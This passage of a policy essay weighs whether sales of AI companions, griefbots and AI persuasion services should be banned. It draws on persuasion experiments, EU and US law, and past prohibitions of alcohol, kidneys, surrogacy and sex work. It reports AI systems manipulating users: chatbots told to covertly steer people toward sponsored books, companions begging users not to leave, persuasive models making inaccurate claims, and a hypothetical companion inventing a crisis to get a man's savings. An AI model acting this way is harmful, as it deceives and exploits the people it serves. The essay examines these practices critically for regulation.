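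Heirs can give that authorisation, so a widow who inherits the rights can approve a griefbot of her husband. Someone who wants to prevent this has to plan ahead. Robin Williams, the American actor, left the rights to his likeness to a charitable foundation and restricted their use for 25 years after his death. Most states also bar executors from reading a dead person's emails unless that person agreed, though this doesn't affect messages already on the widow's own phone.

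The EU's main data protection law doesn't cover the dead and leaves member states to decide whether to protect their data. France lets people leave instructions about what should happen to their data after they die. Living people mentioned in a dead man's messages keep their rights, so his sister might object to a firm using her side of their correspondence. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 1971 that the duty to protect human dignity doesn't end at death, and relatives can sue over degrading portrayals. German heirs can also claim money for unauthorised commercial use, but only for ten years after the death.

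Chinese law comes closest to Öhman and Floridi's comparison. One article of the Civil Code protects a dead person's likeness, reputation, privacy and physical remains, and lets the spouse, children and parents sue. In 2024 the father of Qiao Renliang, a singer and actor who died in 2016, demanded that the makers of AI videos of his son take them down because nobody had asked the family's permission.

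China's draft rules of December 2025 went further, barring firms from offering elderly users a simulation of a relative or anyone else close to them, even for free. This age-based buyer restriction would protect some people from fraud and dependence, but it would also exclude many of the widows who might want the service most. New York's ban on simulated friendship for minors would probably cover the bot for the eight-year-old boy.

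### When a widow stops paying

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, who is 71, pays $20 a month to talk to a simulation of her husband, Tom, who agreed to it before he died. Her son Daniel never liked the idea. After two years and $480, she can no longer afford it and her subscription lapses. The firm could delete the simulation overnight, offer her a free version that recommends a brand of tea, or have the simulation beg her not to let him go.

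| Rule | What changes for Ruth | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sale ban | She never has a subscription to lose, but has to rely on a free service or make her own bot | A free provider can still change or close the bot without warning |
| Advertising ban | The firm can't put product recommendations in Tom's voice | She still loses the bot when she stops paying |
| Duty to provide a dignified ending | She gets notice, time for a last conversation and a copy of her material | She still has to pay if she wants to continue |

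A sale ban would save Ruth $480, but it would also remove the firm that could be obliged to end the simulation decently for her. If she recreated Tom in a general assistant instead, its maker might not know the simulation existed, and a routine update could change it overnight. The ban wouldn't help Daniel either, because he objects to the simulation, not the price. Banning the sale of Tom's data makes more sense, since the firm doesn't need to sell his messages to anyone else to provide Ruth's service.

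An advertising ban addresses a wrong to Tom as well as to Ruth, because he agreed to talk to his wife but didn't agree to promote tea. However, some people who can't afford a subscription would lose the free version. The law should also count a plea in Tom's voice to renew the subscription as advertising. Otherwise the firm could obey the ban and still use him to advertise its own service, which would be its most effective advertisement.

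The duty to provide an ending deals most directly with what happens when a subscription lapses. A law could require 90 days' notice, during which the bot keeps working and the firm sends reminders only in its own name. Ruth could then download Tom's original messages and her conversations with the bot, and choose whether the firm deletes the bot or stores it for a fixed time. If running the bot costs $2 a month, the notice period would cost the firm about $6, or 25 cents a month spread over a two-year subscription.

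Griefbot firms often fail, and a bankrupt firm can't close its bots gradually. The law could make firms set aside the $6 for this when each customer joins, as many places require funeral companies to protect customers' prepayments. A firm with 10,000 customers would hold $60,000, enough for all their bots.

Henry's children need a different version of the duty, because he paid for twenty years of the bot and they want to stop after one. Each of them should be able to stop the bot from contacting them, whoever bought it. Deleting it is harder to justify if a grandchild still wants to use it. If nobody does, the firm should retire the bot and refund the remaining nineteen years to Henry's estate, so that the firm can't profit from ignoring his children's request.

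## Should AI persuasion and attention-holding design be sold?

Firms can sell influence over other people in three ways. They can hold users' attention and sell it to advertisers, as Character.AI does. They can also charge sponsors to have the chatbot recommend their products during a conversation. For example, a tea company could pay for the simulation of Tom to recommend its brand to Ruth. Or they can sell persuasion as a service to a campaign or company that wants to change people's minds.

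When a firm sells AI persuasion or attention-holding design, its client is buying influence over somebody else. Defenders of a controversial sale usually point out that both parties agreed to it, but the client's consent settles very little here because the person being influenced is not a party to the sale. A user who accepts a free app's terms has agreed to something, but can't know then which sponsors will pay, or how upset they will be when a recommendation arrives. A voter who hears from a campaign's chatbot may not have agreed to anything. The case for a restriction therefore depends mostly on how well AI persuades people and what it persuades them to do.

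### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent ebook readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so blind choice would land on a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

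| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without anyone noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

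Replacing the search engine with a chatbot did not significantly change the sponsored books' share as long as the chatbot described the books neutrally. Telling the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share. The warning and labels reduced it by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Having the chatbot hide its persuasion lowered it by 20.5 points, presumably because the chatbot had to hold back.

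It is less clear that the persuasion left anyone worse off. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and hardly moved in the search group, so only a few people minded enough to give the book up. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, which made them as good as the others on average, whereas a company in a real shop might pay for sponsorship because its product sells badly without it.

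Unlike the participants, ordinary shoppers can read reviews, try another shop or put off the purchase, and they would probably take more care over a mattress than over a free ebook. But Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30–45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products. The 61% shows what a firm could do if it told its chatbot to push sponsored goods, though it isn't evidence that any firm does so.

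### Which chatbots carry advertising

According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Google extended advertising in AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, to desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the pilot reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. Microsoft has shown advertisements in its assistant, now called Copilot, since 2023. Meta announced that from December 2025 it would use people's chats with its assistant to choose what they see on Facebook and Instagram, though not in the EU or Britain. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising.

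The firms wrote most of the specific rules themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would show labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, but only to free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. It said advertisers would not influence the answers or see the conversations. It also said it would not show advertisements to users it believed to be under 18, or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics.

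On those terms, ChatGPT resembles the neutral chatbot in the experiment much more than the persuasive one. But OpenAI can change its rules. Salvi and colleagues recall that firms now experimenting with advertising in chat had earlier called it "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Outsiders would also find it hard to detect a breach of those rules without seeing the chatbot's instructions and records.

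Users can partly protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* tested twelve models instructed to favour sponsored products and found that a short request for a table defeated the steering. This helps people who suspect they are being steered, but in Salvi's experiment, fewer than a quarter of the people facing the persuasive, unlabelled chatbot noticed any bias.

### Should companions be free of advertising?

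Users trust an AI companion more than they trust a bookseller, and Figueroa's case for prohibiting covert promotion rests on that trust. In one example, a user confides that they feel unattractive. The companion expresses sympathy, then recommends a beauty product in the same tone. Even if everything it says about the product is true, the user has mistaken an advertisement for sympathy.

Figueroa also argues that the law already restricts sellers who disguise a commercial purpose, and gives two American precedents. In 1997 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, acted against R. J. Reynolds over the cartoon camel in its cigarette advertising. Figueroa reads this as an objection to disguising a sales pitch as children's entertainment. A 2010 statute restricts offers made to online shoppers just after they have paid, when they think they have finished buying. In Europe,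 the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats hiding commercial intent as a misleading omission if it is likely to change what a consumer decides.

These precedents don't all lead to a ban. The European rule seems to require only a label, because a firm can correct a misleading omission by supplying the missing information. Figueroa's suggested amendment to American law would go further and keep even disclosed advertising out of the dialogue and away from the chatbot's persona. Salvi's experiment is evidence for the stronger rule, since more than half of the people who saw warnings and labels still chose a sponsored book. But those people were shopping and expected recommendations. A sales pitch from a companion they had known for months might persuade them more, or it might offend them as the carbonara advertisement offended Bianca.

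The best argument against banning advertising inside the dialogue is that advertising funds access for people who can't afford a subscription. The ban would still allow advertisements beside the dialogue, but these could earn much less. Suppose sponsors paid $1 for every sale above what they would get by chance. At the rates in the experiment, 1,000 conversations with the persuasive chatbot would bring in about $412, and 1,000 with the neutral one about $68. The ban would cost the firm 83% of that income, and some free services might close.

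In that calculation, the firm earns the extra $344 by changing what people choose, and the people who would pay for the free service this way are those who can't afford to avoid it. This seems a bad way to fund access to a companion, even with a label. A general assistant that helps someone compare washing machines is different, because the user is already thinking about a purchase. A rule for assistants could allow paid placement but forbid firms from making the chatbot argue for the sponsor. That ban would have removed most of the effect in Salvi's experiment.

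### Persuasion for a political campaign

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o had a 41% larger effect than a 200-word message from the same model, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

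Giving models information about a participant's views and background made them only 0.43 points more persuasive. An earlier experiment, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and others, 2025), had suggested a larger effect. Among its 900 participants, debating GPT-4 when it had their personal details raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with debating a human. Without the details, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been chance. The British experiments were much larger and tested several ways of tailoring the argument, so they are better evidence on this point.

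Claims presented as facts mattered more. Models told to provide information moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. But models that made more claims were also less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to provide information. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people an estimated 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Nearly 30% of these, or six or seven claims, would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation.

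The inaccuracy may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it didn't become more persuasive. Inaccurate claims seem to be a by-product of packing a conversation with information. If so, a campaign might lose little persuasiveness by checking its chatbot's claims, and a law that held campaigns responsible for false claims would not put honest campaigns at much of a disadvantage.

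These effects would shrink outside an experiment, because the researchers paid people to take part. Participants stayed for seven exchanges on average when two would have earned the fee, but most voters won't seek out a nine-minute argument about housing policy. If 1% of voters talked to the most persuasive version and 40% of the effect lasted a month, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.06 points. If 25% had the same conversation with an assistant they already used, it would move by 1.6 points, which could matter in a close election if people's votes changed too.

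The greater danger is therefore that a firm will sell political campaigns access to people who already trust its chatbot. A revenue-model ban could prohibit paid political persuasion inside assistants and companions but still let users ask them about politics. OpenAI already has a rule that keeps its advertisements away from political conversations.

A general sale ban on persuasion services would achieve less. Hackenburg and colleagues raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9 by training another model to pick its most persuasive replies, which made it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign could do much the same with its own staff or volunteers, without buying the service. Campaigns also pay speechwriters and canvassers, and it would be odd to forbid them to pay for one kind of argument when the objection is to false claims or a hidden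 speaker.

### What Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids

The AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025. Article 5 bans the service itself, so it applies to free systems as well as paid ones. Its prohibition on manipulation applies only when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses techniques that work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
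2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but the system doesn't have to deceive anyone. Loneliness and grief aren't listed, so a court would have to decide whether either could count as a social situation.

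A shop that used Salvi's secretive chatbot would probably meet the first three conditions of the manipulation ban. It would not meet the fourth, significant harm, because the customer would only end up with a slightly less suitable book. AI companions that plead with users who say goodbye typically keep them for another minute or so, which isn't significant harm either, though months of lost sleep might be. A companion that invented a crisis to make a lonely man send it his savings would be a much clearer case.

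The Act also doesn't ban ordinary advertising, since its preamble says that lawful commercial practices aren't harmful manipulation in themselves. Changing somebody's opinion isn't the kind of harm the ban covers either. The Act instead classes AI designed to influence how people vote as high-risk, which imposes duties on the provider without banning the product. A separate EU regulation has required labels on paid political advertising since October 2025.

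Figueroa thinks Article 5 is a poor basis for regulating AI companions because it depends on bad intentions and fixed kinds of vulnerability. The criticism about intentions is only partly right, because Article 5 can apply to a practice that affects behaviour without aiming to. Even so, a firm whose chatbot learned from its training data to beg could still argue that its technique was not "purposefully" manipulative. The criticism about vulnerability is stronger, because an adult with no special weakness may become attached to a companion over several months and only then be easy to exploit. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, also observes that the Act's drafters didn't have relationships with chatbots in mind.

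### New laws on addictive design

Two European proposals would fill part of this gap. The EU KIDS Act, unrelated to the American bill of the same name, dates from 17 September 2026. Roeingh says it would require companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would apply the same duty to general chatbots. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) followed on 11 November and also covers adults. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that no earlier EU legislative text had used the term "addictive design" in its operative provisions.

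Neither proposal is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions on the second, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, apply a year after entering into force and let the Commission fine a firm up to 6% of its worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases.

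Unlike Article 5, the proposal would restrict attention-holding design without requiring significant harm. It would forbid interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it lists ten practices as always unfair. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats the choice to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could therefore act against an AI companion that tricked people into staying, even if they bought nothing and lost only a minute.

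The proposal is milder on features that are addictive but not deceptive. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for daily use and certain AI interactions as examples. Firms would mostly have to let users turn them off. The Commission considered requiring firms to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, expects a repeat of cookie banners, with users clicking through inconvenient settings until they give up. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred that consumers opt in. People who answer such consultations tend to care about the subject already, so this is weak evidence of what the public wants.

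Article 12 of the proposal would also stop firms from using sensitive data, such as information about health, sexuality or political opinions, to profile people and target advertisements at them. The company behind an AI companion would therefore have to ignore much of what users tell the companion when choosing which advertisements to show them. The article would also ban profile-based advertising to anyone the firm knows to be a minor. But the Commission left out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although it had favoured one in its impact assessment. Without that ban, an advertiser might still target someone who had mentioned a broken engagement.

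In the United States, the equivalent laws are mostly about children and social media. Levy reports that California's governor signed a law in September 2026 that prohibits social media platforms from using addictive features for users under 16. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a feed chosen from the minor's data or sends notifications about it overnight. The Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, which she proposed in September 2025. A standalone companion app has no feed and would probably not be covered by either law, though Snapchat's My AI might be, because it is part of a social network. New York's law on AI companions covers some of what these two laws miss.

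The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objects to the whole category. In a statement on the European proposal, ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could just as well describe books or television. That breadth is a real difficulty for Article 17, which covers these features, because people also stay up late reading novels. The clinical objection matters less, because a regulator doesn't need a diagnosis to forbid fake notifications, which are unfair even to someone who checks their phone only twice a day.

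### Persuasion that nobody should ban

Teachers, doctors and shop assistants all try to change what people think or do. A rule against AI persuasion has to allow for similar uses, such as a chatbot that urges a smoker to quit. Legislators could draw the line by asking whether the persuasion is hidden, whether a third party pays for it, or whether it conflicts with the user's interest.

| Case | Hidden? | Does a third party pay? | Against the user's interest? |
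|---|---|---|---|
| A tutoring chatbot urges a pupil to revise | No | Yes, the school | No |
| A health service's chatbot urges a smoker to quit | No | Yes, the state | No |
| A shop's chatbot praises the shop's own coats | No | No | Sometimes |
| An assistant argues for a sponsor's product, with a label | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| A companion recommends a sponsor's product as if from concern | Yes | Yes | Often |
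| A companion begs a user not to leave | Partly: the user can't see why it begs | No | Yes, if the user wants to go |

The test of covertness gives the right result for the teacher, the health service and the shop. It also respects users' right to know when an adviser has been paid, which they need to know to weigh the advice properly. The test works less well for assistants that disclose their sponsorship. Participants in Salvi's study knew about the sponsorship and were still nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book as they would have been by chance.

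Third-party payment is easier to prove because it leaves records, but a test based on it would rule out tutoring and health services along with sponsored persuasion. A better test is whether the payment depends on what the user decides. A school pays for a tutoring chatbot whatever the pupil decides, whereas a sponsor on commission terms pays the firm only if the user buys.

The Digital Fairness Act proposal takes this approach to AI agents that buy things for people. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a clause that applies whenever the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant. The agent must then disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm the purchase, even if the consumer has told it to buy without asking. An agent funded by subscriptions can skip these steps. This gives firms a reason to prefer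 subscriptions, but Salvi's results suggest that many users would confirm the sponsored purchase anyway.

Where disclosure fails, a legislature can ban the commission. Since 2013, British financial advisers have had to charge clients for new advice on retail investments instead of taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend. Customers rely on an adviser in a way they don't rely on a car salesman, whose motives are obvious. An AI companion is closer to the adviser, and so is an assistant that claims to compare products impartially.

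A conflict with the user's interest makes the other two features worrying, but it is the hardest of the three to use as a legal test. Someone has to decide what the user's interest is, and a smoker, for example, may enjoy smoking. Mill's objection to officials making that decision applies here too. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) argues that manipulative and addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. If this is right, regulators could look for the conflict in how a firm earns its money instead of in each user's life. That would still not distinguish a manipulative AI companion from one that people use for hours because they like it.

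A user who says goodbye to an AI companion, or sets a one-hour limit, has told the firm what they want. A rule against designing companions to resist such decisions needs no theory of addiction and no official view of how people should spend their time. The comparison with books doesn't weaken the case for this rule, because a novel can't plead with a reader who has decided to stop. The rule wouldn't help users who never say they want to stop. For them, an off switch may be the most the law can offer without deciding on their behalf.

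## What happened when governments banned sales that people wanted to make?

Users leaving an AI companion would support a rule that stops it from pleading with them to stay, but governments would have to enforce a ban on selling the companion against the wishes of everyone who wants to keep it. Alvin Roth thinks a similar difference largely explains why people obey some bans and evade others.

Hired killers and heroin dealers face similarly harsh sentences under American law, but the two bans have had very different results. *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives Roth's figures. Opioid overdoses have killed more than 100,000 people a year, and over 40% of federal prisoners are serving drug-related sentences. Hired killers commit almost none of the roughly 20,000 murders a year.

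A heroin sale is harder to police than a murder, which has a victim who resists and other people who report it. The buyer and seller both want the deal, so neither calls the police, and in some neighbourhoods everybody else ignores it. Roth told Thought Economics that banning this kind of trade will mostly produce "a black market and a lot of arrests".

Some bans do not create lucrative black markets. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, observes that horsemeat, foie gras and unpasteurised milk are banned in all or parts of the United States, yet criminal gangs are not getting rich from selling them. Most people who want these products will settle for beef or ordinary milk rather than look for a smuggler. Willing buyers and sellers make a black market possible, but the buyers must also want the product enough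 to pay for the risk of supplying it.

*Forbidden Transactions and Black Markets* (Gu, Roth and Wu, 2022) presents a mathematical model of when a government can close a black market. In the model, the chance of success depends on how many people disapprove of the trade and how willing they are to punish it. If both are high enough, even mild penalties work. Otherwise, the market becomes exponentially harder to close as it grows and ages. For example, if every extra thousand sellers halved the chance of closing the market, the government would have a one in two chance against a thousand sellers, but only about one in a thousand against ten thousand.

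### Alcohol

From 1920 to 1933, the United States banned the manufacture, transport and sale of almost every drink with 0.5% alcohol or more. Drinking remained legal, and people could keep liquor at home for themselves, their families and their guests.

Illegal alcohol sales weren't recorded during Prohibition, so economists have to infer how much people drank. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental health and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to 60–70%. Americans were therefore drinking about a third less even after the illegal trade had established itself, contrary to the common belief that they simply carried on as before.

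Economists disagree about how much of this the ban caused, because drinking had started to fall before 1920. Miron (1999) concluded in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* that, after allowing for other influences, Prohibition made only a modest difference to drinking and may even have increased it. He suggests that the ban may have made alcohol more tempting, or barely raised its price because bootleggers avoided taxes and regulations. Dills and Miron (2003) later found in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* that national Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking can cause, by about 10–20%, though earlier state bans had very little effect.

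The case that Prohibition failed relies heavily on the claim that alcohol consumption was rising during the ban. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites an estimate that Americans bought only about 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14, and argues that consumption would probably have passed its old level if the ban had continued. But Miron and Zwiebel found that people drank about the same amount just after repeal as just before it.

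The lack of a jump could mean that the ban had stopped restraining anyone, that people had got used to drinking less, or that they couldn't afford more during the Great Depression. *Did prohibition really work?* (Blocker, 2006) favours the second explanation. Annual consumption had reached 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age before the ban. It was 1.2 gallons after repeal and didn't pass the old peak until the early 1970s, long after the Depression had ended. Almost twenty years later, Blocker reviewed newer research for a reprint, Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, and stood by the essay's main argument.

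Prohibition was most effective against legal businesses. The number of breweries making full-strength beer fell from 1,300 in 1916 to zero ten years later, and the number of legal liquor retailers fell by 90%. This closed the saloons and removed an industry that had recruited new drinkers, although novels and films soon made drinking look glamorous again. The heaviest drinkers may have gained least. Blocker notes that people who wanted liquor badly enough could still find it, while the asylums and self-help societies that had treated alcoholics had disappeared.

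The evidence on whether Prohibition increased murder is mixed. García-Jimeno's *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict* (2016) used data from American cities and attributed a 15% increase in the homicide rate to the enforcement of Prohibition. When cities responded by enforcing the law less strictly, the alcohol market recovered to 60% of its former size. But Livingston's *Murder and the black market* (2016) found that state bans reduced homicides at first and had no measurable effect after three years. LSE's *Evidence from prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014) could reconcile these results, because its data fit a pattern in which violence over the illegal trade increased while drunken violence fell. The combined effect was worst in northern, urban states with large immigrant populations, which are also the places popularly associated with Prohibition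 gangsters.

The effects on health were also mixed. After 1933, states and counties could decide whether to stay dry, which let researchers compare them. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) found that infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that allowed alcohol and by 4.7% in neighbouring dry counties. These increases could amount to 26,960 additional infant deaths by 1939. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2023) found that, between 1990 and 2004, people born in wet states in the 1930s died at a higher rate than those born in dry states.

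*Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (2020) found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6% in cities that repealed the ban on alcohol, probably because fewer people were drinking contaminated liquor. Jacks and his co-authors still conclude that repeal was likely bad for public health overall. Although Prohibition made illegal liquor more dangerous, it may have saved lives by reducing how much people drank.

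These estimates give a rough check on the invented companion app with 1,000 subscribers, 100 of them heavy users. A ban was better than doing nothing only if fewer than about 22 heavy users moved to a more harmful supplier. If they behaved like drinkers under Prohibition, about 30 would move in the first years and 60 to 70 later, so the ban would be worse than doing nothing throughout. If the illegal app were no more harmful than the legal one, the ban would be slightly better than doing nothing with 30 people moving (a loss of $6,000 a month against $6,500), but worse with 65 (a loss of $13,000). The comparison is loose because the Prohibition estimates are for the amount people drank, not the number of drinkers.

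### Kidneys

In 1984, the United States made it a crime to buy or sell an organ for transplant, and Western European countries have similar laws. Donors may still recover expenses such as travel.

Nobody has an exact count of the illegal organ trade, but *The state of the international organ trade* (Shimazono, 2007) estimated that about 5% of the world's transplant recipients in 2005 had bought an organ abroad. A transplant needs surgeons, an operating theatre, tests and years of follow-up, so an illegal one is hard to hide in a country with strict inspections. Patients travel to places with weaker controls instead, and Roth says that some have surgery outside well-equipped hospitals.

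The sellers often do badly. *Economic and Health Consequences of Selling a Kidney in India* (Goyal et al., 2002) reports a survey of 305 people in Chennai who had sold a kidney. They received $1,070 on average. Nearly all had sold to pay off debts, and about three quarters of those people were still in debt when surveyed. India had banned the trade in 1994, though some of them had sold before then. Supporters of a ban can argue that it should prevent this kind of exploitation, while opponents can argue that illegal sellers have no enforceable contract and no right to medical care afterwards.

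Iran is the only country where people may legally sell a kidney, according to Coy in *Horsemeat, Prostitution and Kidney Sales*. Two Iranian transplant specialists, Ghods and Savaj, reported in 2006 that regulated payment had eliminated the country's kidney waiting list by 1999. They also thought it had reduced the pressure on patients' relatives to donate, as Roth notes. Critics reply that a waiting list leaves out patients whom no doctor has referred, and that most of the sellers are poor. Iran's experience shows that a legal trade can supply many more kidneys from living donors, but it doesn't show what payment would do in a country with different hospitals, incomes and religious views.

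Elsewhere, the ban on selling kidneys has led to a shortage, and Roth says that most people who need a transplant will die without getting one. He has partly responded by helping to provide a legal substitute. In a kidney exchange, two patients whose relatives are willing but incompatible donors swap those donors without payment. These exchanges now account for about 30% of American kidney transplants from living donors, and they leave fewer people with a reason to break the law.

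### Commercial surrogacy

Countries have different laws on whether a woman may carry a child for somebody else. Germany and Spain outlaw surrogacy. Britain allows it but forbids paying the surrogate more than her expenses, while many American states allow commercial contracts. California has become a popular destination because its contracts are reliable and the birth certificate names the intended parents.

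Roth and Wang refer to numerous German and Spanish couples who went abroad for a surrogate and then had trouble bringing the baby home. Nobody has a reliable count, so we can't tell what share of couples a ban stops. Caulkins thinks people from countries with bans could plausibly spend billions of dollars a year abroad, though he warns that it's unclear where published estimates of the whole market come from.

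Commercial surrogacy has moved from country to country as governments restricted it. India, Thailand and Nepal all stopped serving foreign couples in 2015. Some clinics then moved to Cambodia, which announced its own ban in 2016. Depending on one's view of the work, each ban protected some local women from exploitation or took away their income. Each ban also gave clinics in countries that still allowed surrogacy reason to expect more customers.

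Where paid surrogacy is legal, a surrogate can earn $35,000 to $100,000 per pregnancy, and the parents also pay for clinics and flights. Roth therefore argues that a national ban mostly stops people who can't afford to travel. A supporter could agree and still think the ban worthwhile, because it stops firms from recruiting poor women at home and makes surrogacy rarer.

Governments' only good opportunity to enforce a surrogacy ban is when the parents try to register the child. But refusing to recognise the parents punishes the child for what the parents did, and German and Spanish courts have been finding ways to avoid that. Italy went further in 2024 and made it a crime for Italians to use a surrogate abroad, even where surrogacy is legal.

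### Buying sex

In 1999 Sweden made it a crime to buy sex but not to sell it. This approach, now called the Nordic model, aims to reduce demand without punishing prostitutes. A Swedish government inquiry reported in 2010 that street prostitution had halved. Supporters take this as proof that the law works and has changed what men think they may buy. Critics answer that street prostitution is only the most visible part of the trade, and that much of the trade was moving indoors and online anyway.

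Other evidence is less encouraging. Northern Ireland adopted a similar law against buying sex in 2015, and an official review four years later found no sign that it had reduced demand. *Banning the purchase of sex increases cases of rape* (Ciacci, 2024) estimates that Sweden's law raised the number of rapes by 44–62%. Sweden also widened its legal definition of rape in 2005, so any study of this period has to separate the effects of the two changes.

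Rhode Island's legislature unintentionally legalised indoor prostitution when it changed a law in 1980, according to UCLA Luskin's *Decriminalized Prostitution in Rhode Island Led to Fewer Rape, Gonorrhea Cases*. Nobody noticed until 2003, when police took several prostitutes to court and lost. The state closed the loophole in 2009.

Cunningham and Shah (2018), in *Decriminalizing Indoor Prostitution*, compared Rhode Island with a weighted mix of other states to estimate what would have happened if a court had not decriminalised indoor prostitution there. The indoor sex trade grew, but in an early version of the study they estimated that decriminalisation led to 824 fewer reported rapes from 2004 to 2009 and 1,035 fewer cases of gonorrhoea among women. In the published version, they put these falls at 30% and over 40%.

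Those effects are large for a single small state, and something else might have changed there at the same time. The figures for rape and gonorrhoea also don't measure human trafficking, which some economic theories predict would increase, according to Chicago Policy Review's *The Effect of Decriminalizing Prostitution on Public Health and Safety*. People who share Debra Satz's worry about the standing of women would count the growth of the trade as a harm in itself.

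Rhode Island's experience isn't a direct test of the Nordic model, though critics of the model often cite it. The court's decision decriminalised both buying and selling, so it can't show whether punishing only buyers is better or worse than punishing both. Ciacci's study is more relevant to that question. Together, the two studies give a legislature some reason to expect that suppressing the trade will increase sexual violence, while the evidence that the Nordic model makes the trade much smaller is weak.

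### What a leaking ban can still do

During Prohibition, alcohol consumption stayed below its old level even though anybody could find a bootlegger, so the appearance of a black market does not by itself show that a ban has failed. Caulkins adds that successful bans are easy to overlook because they leave no troublesome illegal market. American restrictions on fireworks appear to have reduced eye injuries, and no large criminal trade grew up around them.

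A ban can also keep a product from becoming more intense. Before 2000, the marijuana that American police seized never averaged more than 5% THC, the chemical that makes people high. Soon after legalisation, licensed shops were routinely selling flower labelled at more than 20%. Sports betting used to involve a trip to a casino or racetrack. Now people can bet on their phones during a match, on one player's performance or on a combination of results. Potency can also rise under a ban, as it did during Prohibition, because whiskey was easier to smuggle than beer. But legal firms have engineers, shops and advertising budgets that smugglers lack. An illegal companion app might be just as clingy as a legal one, but its makers would have more trouble reaching ten million people.

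Many of the most successful bans apply to only one version of a product. American shops can't sell a walk-behind power mower without a control that stops the blade when the user lets go. Caulkins notes that violent gangs haven't undermined this rule by selling the banned mowers. A legal mower cuts grass just as well, so few people would seek out a dangerous one. A ban on locked voice messages in companion apps would be similar, because users would keep the companion and lose only a sales method they never asked for.

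### Conditions for success

These cases suggest that a ban on sales is more likely to work under six conditions: someone involved in the trade objects to it, inspectors can find the sellers, buyers have a less harmful substitute, the public will support enforcement, buyers can't easily reach foreign suppliers, and the market is still small and new. The table applies these conditions to a ban on selling three AI services.

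| Question | Paid companion | Griefbot | Persuasion service for campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
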